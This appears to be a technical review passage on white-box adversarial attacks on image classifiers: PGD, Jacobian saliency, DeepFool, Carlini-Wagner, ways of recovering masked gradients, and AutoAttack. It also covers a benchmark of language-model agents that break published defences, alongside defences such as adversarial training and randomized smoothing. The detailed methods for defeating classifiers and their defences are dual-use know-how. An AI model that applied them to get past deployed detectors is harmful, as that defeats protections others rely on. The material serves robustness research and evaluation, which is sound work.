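Each step from each start requires one run of backpropagation. The step size matters because a run of small steps may not cross a pixel's permitted range. Mądry and colleagues attacked MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. A random start can put a pixel at one end of its range, 0.6 away from the other end, which 40 steps can't reach because they cover only 0.4. A longer run should therefore do somewhat better, and it did. Against an adversarially trained network, 40 steps from one start left an accuracy of 93.2%, 100 steps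 left 91.8%, and 100 steps from each of 20 starts left 89.3%. The fast gradient sign method left 95.6%.

The differences were larger on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, where another such network was 56.1% accurate under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing that network with only the single-step attack would have overestimated its robust accuracy by more than 10 points.

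PGD can still get stuck at a local maximum, a point where every small move lowers the loss even though a more distant point within the budget has a higher loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better points than PGD. They acknowledge that their experiment can't rule out isolated maxima that gradients don't lead to. The conjecture also gives little assurance of robustness when the gradients are uninformative, as they were for the overconfident PDF detectors. AutoAttack, a later combination of attacks, addresses some of these failures.

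### Changing only a few features

PGD with an L-infinity budget usually alters almost every pixel. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian saliency map attack, which is designed to change as few pixels as possible. This is the second form of the problem with the L0 norm. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives with one row for each output of the network and one column for each input feature, so it holds the gradients of all the outputs.

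The attack scores each feature i for a target class t. Let A be the derivative of output t with respect to feature i, and B the sum of the derivatives of all other outputs with respect to i.

score = A × |B| if A ≥ 0 and B ≤ 0, and otherwise 0

A high score means that raising the feature increases the network's output for the target class and decreases its output for the others. The attacker raises the highest-scoring features to their maximum, removes them from the list of candidates and recomputes the Jacobian. The attacker repeats these steps until the network outputs the target class or the number of altered features reaches a limit.

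Very few single pixels satisfy both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues scored pairs. In their example, one pixel has A = 5 and B = 0.1 and another has A = −0.5 and B = −6. Each fails one condition and scores zero alone. Added together, they give A = 4.5 and B = −5.9, for a score of 26.6. They also took the derivatives before the softmax step, because softmax produced extreme derivatives that made the scores less accurate.

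The search is greedy and never undoes an earlier choice, so it may change more pixels than necessary. The computation also grows very quickly with image size. A digit image with 784 pixels has about 307,000 pairs, which Papernot and colleagues could process in less than a second per image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features and about 11 billion pairs.

On MNIST, the attack altered 32 pixels on average when it succeeded. It turns those pixels fully white, so people can easily see them. Papernot and colleagues found that online participants correctly named about 90% of altered digits when the attack had changed no more than roughly 14% of the pixels, compared with 95% of unaltered digits.

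### Finding the smallest change

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), looks for the shortest route to the decision boundary. With two classes and a single output f whose sign gives the class, a linear classifier has an exact answer:

r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

For the logistic classifier, this formula gives the change of length 0.426 from the previous section. For a deep network the formula is only approximate, so DeepFool applies it repeatedly, recomputing f and its gradient at each new point, until the class changes. The steps usually converge to a point on the boundary, so DeepFool then multiplies the total change by 1.02 to cross it.

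With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class k as

|f_k − f_y| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_y‖

where f_k and f_y are now the outputs for class k and for the original class. It steps towards the nearest rival. This suits an untargeted goal but requires a gradient for every class the attacker wants to consider. In the experiments it typically needed fewer than three rounds.

In the two-feature example, DeepFool moves straight to (0.24, 0.32), the nearest point on the boundary, at a distance of 0.4. Its L-infinity version does slightly worse. The first step goes to (0.286, 0.286), past the point where the slope changes, and the second goes to (0.253, 0.318). The largest change to either feature is therefore 0.318, whereas the smallest possible is 0.3125, at (0.25, 0.3125). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the method is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest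 change. An attack of this kind therefore gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

The Carlini-Wagner attack spends far more computation to get closer to the minimum, and it can aim at a chosen class. It builds on the first attack on deep image classifiers, by Szegedy and colleagues, which replaced the hard requirement of a wrong answer with a penalty. Their attack minimised

c · ‖δ‖² + L(x + δ, t)

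and tried different values of c by bisection, repeatedly halving the range in which the best value could lie. Cross-entropy is an awkward penalty for this purpose. It never quite reaches zero, so the search can go on paying for more confidence in class t after the classifier has already given the wrong answer.

Carlini and Wagner compared several alternatives and found that the choice greatly affects how well an attack works. The loss most associated with them is a margin of logits. With Z for the logits, the L2 version minimises

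‖δ‖² + c · max( (largest Z among classes other than t) − Z_t, −κ )

At κ = 0, the second term is positive while some other class is ahead of t and zero once t leads. After that, the optimiser only has to reduce the size of the change. A larger κ requires class t to lead by a set amount, which produces a more confident error. To keep pixels in the valid range, the attack writes each new pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimises w, which can take any value.

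A larger weight c lets the attack change the input more to get a wrong answer. In the two-feature example with κ = 0, the penalty equals the margin, or zero if the margin is negative. At c = 1 the minimum lies at (0.15, 0.20), where the margin is still 0.075, so the attack fails. At c = 2 it lies at (0.24, 0.32), on the boundary. Bisection between these two values converges to c = 1.6, the smallest weight that reaches the boundary. A tiny positive κ then takes the input across. In deep networks, by contrast, a weight that is much too large tends to lead the optimiser to an adversarial input that is further from the original than necessary. Each value of c requires a new optimisation, often with hundreds or thousands of gradient steps, so the attack is much slower than a short run of PGD.

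Working with logits also bypasses defensive distillation, a popular defence at the time. This defence trains one network with softened outputs (the logits divided by a constant), then trains a second network to reproduce them. The second network produces very large logits in normal use, so its softmax output saturates like that of the rescaled logistic classifier. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the correct class almost vanishes, but the gradient of the logit margin does not.

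Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) got the Jacobian saliency map approach working again by shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two other minor changes. The modified attack made the network assign the chosen class to 96.4% of MNIST images. Their later attacks succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation.

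### The original results

These attacks date from 2014 to 2017. Their first results are now mainly of historical interest because researchers tested the attacks on networks that are small or outdated by current standards.

| Attack | Network and data | Limit on the change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign (2014) | Maxout network, MNIST | L-infinity, 0.25 | 89.4% wrong |
| Fast gradient sign (2014) | Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.1 on rescaled data | 87.2% wrong |
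| Jacobian saliency map (2015) | LeNet, MNIST | 14.5% of pixels | 97.1% reached the chosen class |
| DeepFool (2015) | GoogLeNet, ImageNet | None | Average change of 0.19% of the image's L2 length |
| Carlini-Wagner (2016) | Distilled networks, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | None | 100% reached the chosen class |
| PGD, 20 steps (2017) | Adversarially trained ResNet, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.2% wrong |

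The table does not show which attack is strongest. PGD has the lowest figure because it faced the only network in the table with adversarial training, and that figure includes the 12.7% of images that the network got wrong without any attack. The 100% success rate for Carlini-Wagner was measured without a limit on the change, and such a rate means little unless the changes are small. In this case they were small. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner could make a network fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. A very large limit also makes the task trivial. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

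On GoogLeNet, the fast gradient sign method needed an average change about 25 times as long as DeepFool's, although it took 80 milliseconds per image instead of 800. Part of the difference in size comes from how Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the methods. They gave the fast method a single ε for the whole dataset, just large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, whereas DeepFool fitted the change to each image. They also measured length in the L2 norm, which does not suit a method that changes every pixel by the same amount. In the L-infinity norm, DeepFool's changes were still about two to three times smaller on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On some datasets the fast method never fooled the network on every image, however large ε became, just as no single step works in the two-feature example.

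Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar pattern on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A single step roughly halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 network at the smallest budget they tried, 2/255. Raising the budget made little further difference until about 32/255, above which the noise began to destroy the image. Their iterative attacks caused more errors with finer changes. The targeted version, aimed at the least likely class, made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

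These methods are still used on newer networks than those they were developed for. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD arguably the most widely used attack of its kind. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) still name the fast gradient sign method, PGD and Carlini-Wagner as the representative white-box attacks, and report that current models combining vision and language remain vulnerable. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) report in *OTI* that full access to the gradients allows nearly perfect attacks. They also found that images with small objects and faint textures are easier to attack, which is one reason an attack's success rate depends on the test images as well as the network.

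### Staying within the budget without projection

PGD may leave the permitted region at any step and then has to project its way back. For L-infinity and L2 budgets that takes one simple formula. For an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, it requires a more elaborate procedure. The Frank-Wolfe method, a much older technique from mathematical optimisation, avoids projection altogether. At each round the attacker takes the gradient g of the loss at the current point and finds the permitted change v that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear:

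- L-infinity budget: v = ε · sign(g)
- L2 budget: v = ε · g / ‖g‖
- L1 budget: v puts the whole of ε on the one feature with the largest derivative in absolute value

The new change is a weighted average of the old one and v:

δ_new = (1 − γ) · δ_old + γ · v

An average of two permitted changes is always permitted, so no projection is needed. A common choice for γ in round k, counting from zero, is 2/(k + 2). In the two-feature example, the first round moves to (0.5, 0.5), the same point that the fast gradient sign method reaches. The second round gives (−0.167, 0.5) with a margin of 0.05, and the third gives (0.167, 0.5) with a margin of −0.05, which changes the decision.

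*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compared this approach with PGD under L1 budgets. Its main CIFAR-10 test used a ResNet-56 with 94.37% accuracy.

| Attack, with a budget of 64/255 | Accuracy afterwards | Colour values changed, of 3,072 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 10 steps, L1 | 94.19% | 2,957 |
| Frank-Wolfe, 10 steps, L1 | 92.08% | 2.8 |
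| Fast gradient sign, L-infinity | 20.9% | 3,072 |

Frank-Wolfe beat PGD, but both effects were tiny. An L1 budget of 64/255 allows a single colour value to change by a quarter of its range, or all 3,072 values to change by less than 0.0001 each. PGD spread its budget over nearly all the values and had almost no effect. A fairer comparison would use a projected method whose steps also favour the largest derivatives. The third row is not comparable with the others, because an L-infinity budget of the same size permits a total change 3,072 times as large.

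The reported speed advantage may also be overstated. On this network, one round of Frank-Wolfe took 1.3 milliseconds per image and the fast gradient sign method took 154, although both need just one gradient and neither needs an L1 projection. Most of that difference probably comes from how the code ran. On a Vision Transformer, a more recent type of image network, the accuracies listed for 10 rounds of Frank-Wolfe are identical to those for the ResNet, which looks like a copying error. After 5 rounds, the transformer's accuracy had dropped only from 97.28% to 97.21%. Adding momentum to Frank-Wolfe, or letting it step away from earlier choices, brought no significant gain.

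Despite these problems, it still makes sense to match the method to the norm, so that an attacker who wants to change only a few features takes steps that change only a few. The experiment gives no reason to replace PGD for L-infinity budgets.

### When the features are not pixels

All these methods assume that the attacker can change each feature slightly and independently of the others. Even images don't fully meet this assumption, because ordinary files store only whole brightness levels. DeepFool's average change on GoogLeNet is about a quarter of a level for a pixel of medium brightness, so saving the image could round much of it away. An attacker should therefore save the image before checking that the network still misclassifies it.

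Gradient steps are harder to apply to tabular data. A housing column might have the categories "renter", "owner" and "lives with family", which a network usually receives as three numbers, one of them 1 and the others 0. A gradient step could produce 0.8 renter and 0.2 owner, which isn't a valid category. The attacker can instead use the gradient to rank switches from one category to another. If the loss has a derivative of 0.1 for "renter", 0.5 for "owner" and 0.8 for "lives with family", switching from renter to owner should raise the loss by about 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and switching from renter to living with family should raise it by about 0.7. These estimates may be inaccurate because the gradient describes the effect of small changes and a switch is a large one, so the attacker should run the network on the most promising candidates and keep the one that works best.

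Some columns depend on others. Take a loan applicant with an income of 40,000, debts of 12,000 and a third column for the ratio of debts to income, 0.3. Changing the debts without the ratio gives an impossible record that a simple check would reject. The remedy is to let the attacker change only the independent columns and to recompute the rest, which also changes the gradient. Suppose that, for each extra thousand of debt, the approval logit rises by 0.02 if the ratio stays fixed, and that the logit has a derivative of −3 with respect to the ratio. An extra thousand of debt raises the ratio by 1/40, so the full effect is

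0.02 − 3/40 = −0.055

According to the ordinary input gradient, the applicant should borrow more to win approval, but according to the corrected one, they should borrow less. Other constraints allow changes in only one direction. For example, the attack on PDF detectors could add keywords but not remove them. To enforce such a constraint, the attacker changes the projection step to restore a feature's original value after any forbidden decrease. Attacks that alter few features are attractive in these settings, and Papernot and colleagues expected theirs to help with malware, where most changes risk breaking the program.

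Text raises both problems at once. A language classifier represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers, but a small step usually lands on a point that corresponds to no word. As with categories, the attacker can use the gradient to rank replacements. To estimate the effect of a swap, they subtract the old embedding from the new one, multiply each entry of the difference by the matching entry of the gradient, and add up the products. The usual norms don't measure whether a swap preserves the meaning. Replacing "good" with "awful" in a film review changes one word, but it also changes the correct label, so a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake. Attackers must therefore restrict the candidates, for example to synonyms or plausible typing errors, and some of the results will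 still read oddly.

### Objects in front of a camera

An attacker who uses a physical object does not control the exact pixel values that reach the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still fool a network after being printed and photographed. They used an office printer and a phone, held by hand roughly straight in front of the page in ordinary indoor light, and cropped the photos automatically. They then calculated a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network classified correctly once photographed. If 100 images fooled the network as files and it classified 30 of them correctly as photographs, the rate would be 30%.

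A large fraction of the adversarial images survived being printed and photographed, even though the attack didn't account for the printer or the camera. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, images made with the fast gradient sign method survived best and those aimed at the least likely class survived worst. This order was the reverse of how the methods ranked when the images stayed on the computer. A plausible reason is that the iterative attacks rely on finely adjusted patterns, which a slight blur or shift can spoil, while the fast gradient sign method makes a coarser change in a single step.

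A real object also has to work from many angles. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a method for this called expectation over transformation. Instead of the loss for one image, the attacker maximises the average loss over randomly chosen views, which may differ in rotation, position, distance or lighting:

maximise the average of L(T(x + δ), y) over random transformations T

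At each step the attacker draws a batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results. Suppose that darkening a certain spot on an object lowers the loss by 0.4 per unit when the camera is in front, but raises it by 0.3 when the camera is on the left or the right. An attacker who considers only the front view would brighten the spot. But darkening it raises the average loss over the three views by about 0.07 per unit, so darkening is the better choice. This method requires one run of backpropagation per view at every step, and usually a larger change to the input, since the same pattern has to work in every view. The paper reports three-dimensional adversarial objects as well as flat images.

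Many physical attacks aren't designed to be invisible. Kurakin and colleagues contrast their printed images, in which every pixel could change slightly, with the glasses frames that Sharif and colleagues designed in 2016 to fool face recognition. Sharif's attacker could change only the pixels on the frames, but by as much as necessary. The adversarial patch, a printed image that causes a chosen error when someone places it in a scene, grew out of expectation over transformation and also allows large changes within a limited area.

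## How robustness to white-box attacks is tested and trained

A successful attack proves that an adversarial input exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. Defensive distillation, for example, withstood most attacks until Carlini and Wagner changed the attack's objective. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can lower it. To prove that a classifier is robust, a defender has to show that no attack works.

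### Masked gradients and how attackers recover them

Many defences seem to work because they make the gradient unreliable, which researchers call gradient masking. Adversarial inputs still exist, but an attacker who follows the gradient doesn't reach them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three ways defences mask gradients and developed attacks to overcome each one.

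Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. Suppose the owner of the four-feature logistic classifier rounds each feature to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before classifying the input. Rounding doesn't change the input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4), so the logit is still 1. But rounding also removes any tiny change to a feature, so every entry of the input gradient is zero and projected gradient descent (PGD) has no direction to follow.

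The attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the whole defence as usual to compute the output but replaces the blocked step with a similar smooth function during backpropagation. Rounding changes its input only slightly, so the attacker can replace it with a function that returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. This recovers the gradient of the logit, (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5). Moving each feature by 0.31 against its sign gives (0.29, 0.51, 0.09, 0.71), which the defence rounds to (0.2, 0.6, 0, 0.8). The logit becomes −0.6, which changes the decision. Rounding raised the necessary budget only from 0.25 to just over 0.3, although the zero gradient made the classifier look completely safe.

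The attacker should use the substitute only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward pass too, the attack on one defence failed completely and the attack on another became many times less effective.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the input or the network at each use. The gradient for one random draw may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. This is expectation over transformation again, applied to the defence's random changes instead of the camera angles.

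Vanishing or exploding gradients usually arise when a defence passes the input through many rounds of computation, such as an optimisation loop that replaces each image with the closest one an image generator can produce. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives from all the rounds, so 100 rounds with a derivative of 0.9 each shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size. The attacker can avoid this by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. If a function h(z) produces such images from a code z, the attacker can optimise z without differentiating through the loop.

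Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 machine learning conference whose designers had claimed white-box robustness but had not proved it. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Six of those failed completely, with accuracies between 0% and 9% under the designers' own perturbation budgets, and the seventh failed partially, with an accuracy of 55% on MNIST. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues did not mask its gradients and kept an accuracy of 47%.

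The same paper lists symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial inputs that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs.

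The last symptom is conclusive. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change could replace the whole picture, so any success rate below 100% means that the attack isn't working properly.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed such a test, and broke every one. In most cases, the attacks reduced accuracy to that of a baseline network, which meant the defence had added no robustness.

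Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Their designers had often tested them with an attack that had broken an older defence, without adapting it to the new one. Some had used an attack that maximised a loss that could be high even when the classifier was right, so even finding the highest loss might not have caused a misclassification. Others had combined their defence with adversarial training and claimed that the two together were stronger. Many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the extra defence weakened the attack that generated the training examples.

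Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail in general. But they did not choose them by outcome, and their success in breaking all 13 is strong evidence that designers are poor judges of their own defences. No single strategy would have broken all 13, so they concluded that testers can't automate adaptive attacks.

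### The four parts of AutoAttack

Testers can automate a minimum test of robustness with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail.

| Part | How it searches | What it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
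| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size | A badly chosen step size |
| Auto-PGD with a ratio of logits | The same search, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | Gradients that vanish because the logits are large |
| FAB | Looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, as DeepFool does | Failures common to attacks that raise a loss within a fixed budget |
| Square Attack | Changes random squares of the image and keeps changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries | Masked gradients, since it uses none |

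Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. Halving would have helped in the earlier two-feature example, where PGD's fixed steps were too long to reach the lowest margin.

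The ratio of logits deals with overconfident networks. For an input of class y, it is

−(logit of y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the cat picture with logits 2, 1 and −1, this gives −(2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or −0.33. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost vanish, but the ratio would still be −0.33. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every colour value, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the network's logits by a constant made the attack work without changing any of the network's decisions. AutoAttack uses a variant of this ratio that aims at a chosen class.

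Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 networks from 35 papers. It produced a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but two networks, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest attack possible.

In *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, Talluri (2026) cites a later attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The review also covers diffusion purification, in which an image generator cleans each input before the network classifies it. Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that the method's apparent robustness collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and sampled its random process enough times.

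Wang developed the nearest-average rule into a full defence whose output can jump after a small change to the input. Wang warned that an ordinary test would make this defence seem more secure than it is, and proposed combining AutoAttack with attacks computed on several surrogate models, including the original network without the defence.

### Language models as attackers

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could take over designing attacks. For each defence, an agent received the paper and code and had to produce adversarial images that defeated it. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 more from a self-study course, where known defences were rewritten to be easy to analyse.

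An agent using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the others. A stronger model broke 54% of the course versions and 21% of the others. Giving an agent the published paper showing how a defence had already been broken did not significantly improve its results. Untidy research code probably explains much of the gap between the two sets. The researchers struggled with such code too, and could run the defences from only 46 of the 211 papers that came with code.

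These results date from March 2025, and language models have improved greatly since, so they are best read as a lower bound on what current models can do. They already weaken the claim that testers can't automate adaptive attacks. However, a successful attack on the benchmark doesn't prove that a defence is broken, because the researchers may have used a simplified version of the defence or poor settings.

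### Why gradients from one network fool another

A tester can also get around masked gradients by computing the attack on a surrogate. Attackers do the same when they can't see the target's weights. The surrogate needs to resemble the target only roughly. Suppose the target is the logistic classifier with weights 2, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, and the surrogate has weights 1.5, −0.5, −0.2 and −1. The surrogate has the wrong sign for the third feature, so changing every feature by ε lowers the target's logit by

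(2 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.5)ε = 3ε

instead of 4ε. The attacker needs a budget of 0.33 rather than 0.25.

With thousands of features, even a poor surrogate can be useful to an attacker. In the earlier example with 3,072 equally weighted colour values, a surrogate that gets only 60% of the signs right would let the attacker move the logit about 11 times as far as random noise of the same size. Networks trained on similar data can agree on more than 60% of the signs because they tend to learn the same non-robust features.

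Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and compared them under common settings, using 1,000 ImageNet images, an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and, in most cases, a ResNet-50 surrogate. The table gives the share of adversarial images that each network misclassified.

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Vision Transformer |
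| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| The same, 10 small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| 10 steps with momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |

Repeating the gradient step makes the attack nearly perfect on the surrogate but less effective on other networks, probably because it exploits details specific to the surrogate. Momentum carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, and variance tuning also uses gradients at nearby points. Both make the attack depend less on the gradient at any single point. Resisting only the plain iterative attack is very weak evidence that a defence is robust.

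Several methods failed to beat established ones when all were tested with the same budget, surrogate and images. The momentum attack had an average success rate of 38.3% across 13 networks and defences, compared with 31.4%, 32.3% and 36.3% for three later attacks in the same family. Wang and colleagues suggest that some earlier papers had compared their methods with inadequate baselines.

### A test case from 2026

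In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proposed a defence that shows why a tester needs several kinds of attack. They trained classifiers by reinforcement learning. For each image, the network samples a class, half the time from its own softmax output and half the time uniformly from all classes, and receives a reward if the class is correct. Ordinary training instead computes the loss directly from the correct label.

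On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network trained this way was 55.8% accurate under 250 steps of PGD, compared with 5.0% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only about two points lower. The high accuracy under attack was a warning sign, because the L2 budget of 7 was 14 times the usual 0.5 for this dataset and would allow an attacker to change every colour value by 32 on the 0–255 scale.

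| Attack | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, and FAB | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD images made on an ordinarily trained network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The advantage almost disappears under AutoAttack. The main text does not state AutoAttack's budget, but it was probably smaller than plain PGD's, because the ordinary network did better under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD. The Square Attack result may not be independent evidence, because AutoAttack normally runs each attack only on images that the previous attacks failed on, and these figures look like running totals.

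The transfer test gave clearer evidence. PGD images made with the reinforcement-learning network's own gradients reduced its accuracy to 49%, while images made on an ordinary network reduced it to 8%. The attack that didn't use the target's gradients was therefore much more effective than the one that did, which is one of the symptoms on Athalye and colleagues' list. Zou and colleagues also found that gradients from successive PGD steps pointed in similar directions for the ordinary network (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but in slightly opposing directions for the reinforcement-learning network (about −0.2), so the attacker's steps partly cancelled out.

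Zou and colleagues accept that their method makes adversarial inputs harder to find but does not remove them. They recommend combining it with adversarial training, which gave 36.3% accuracy under Auto-PGD, compared with 24.9% for adversarial training alone. This gain is less certain because they used a weak, single-step form of adversarial training, and because their reinforcement-learning networks made 2,000 passes through the data rather than 100, so longer training may account for some of it. They ran standard gradient-free and transfer attacks but none designed for reinforcement learning, and they warn that such attacks may reveal further weaknesses.

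### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training has held up better than the defences that rely on masking. It looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even after the most damaging change within the budget:

minimise over θ: the average over training examples of [ maximum of L(x + δ, y; θ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it:

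1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Attack each one with a few steps of PGD, using the input gradient of the current network.
3. Give the altered examples their original labels and compute the parameter gradient of the loss.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient, then take the next batch.

The attack has to start afresh for each batch because changing the weights also changes which inputs fool the network.

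An example shows how adversarial training produces robustness and why it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Suppose two classes differ slightly in each of 400 features. Every feature averages +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with normally distributed variation that has a standard deviation of 0.5. A single feature identifies the class only 54% of the time. If the features vary independently, their average identifies it 97.7% of the time, so ordinary training will use them all. But an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 can shift every feature by 0.1 towards the other class, which reverses the pattern and cuts the accuracy to 2.3%. Adversarial training therefore gives these features no weight, which stops the attacker from exploiting them but also removes the accuracy they provided on unaltered inputs.

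The inner attack also makes training slow. With seven steps of PGD, each batch requires eight runs of backpropagation instead of one. A single-step attack would reduce this to two but can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy under PGD collapses while the network still resists the single-step attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) links the collapse to abnormal training examples whose perturbations fail to mislead the network. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, which produces more such examples. Lin prevented the collapse by suppressing these examples during training.

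A common variant, TRADES, takes the ordinary loss on the unaltered input and adds a penalty for the largest change in the network's output that an attacker can cause within the budget. The designer can adjust the penalty's weight to trade accuracy for robustness. Talluri cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings, so adversarially trained networks also need thorough testing.

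Protection against one kind of change to an input does not reliably extend to others. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L-infinity attacks gives limited robustness under other norms. Talluri describes a benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Under the most damaging attack, the networks did worse than random guessing.

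### A guaranteed radius from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that covers attacks nobody has invented yet. The user takes a classifier f, adds random noise to many copies of the input, and returns the class that f chooses most often. The noise in each feature is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Suppose f chooses the leading class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an L2 length below

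R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. Since p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A, a simpler and slightly more cautious version is R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The logistic classifier shows where the formula comes from. The example input is at an L2 distance of 0.426 from the decision boundary. With σ = 0.25, this is 1.71 standard deviations, so the noisy copies stay on the correct side 95.6% of the time. The formula then gives R = 0.25 × 1.71, which equals the distance apart from rounding. A flat boundary like this one is the worst case, so the same p_A guarantees at least this radius for a boundary of any shape.

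For a deep network, the user has to estimate p_A from samples. If f gives the same answer for 1,000 noisy copies, the user can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above 99.3%. With σ = 0.25, that certifies a radius of 0.62, but the network has to run 1,000 times for one decision. More noise can increase the radius but makes the inputs harder to classify.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. It guarantees that the answer will stay the same, but the answer may still be wrong. It also guarantees little against L-infinity attacks on large inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by 2.9/255 exceeds an L2 radius of 0.62. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

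### The price in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. The most robust network on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, was a WideResNet-94-16 that Amini and colleagues had modified with the MeanSparse method. It had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. On ImageNet, Amini and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 62.12% in 2024 under a budget of 4/255. All the networks in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have surpassed these figures.

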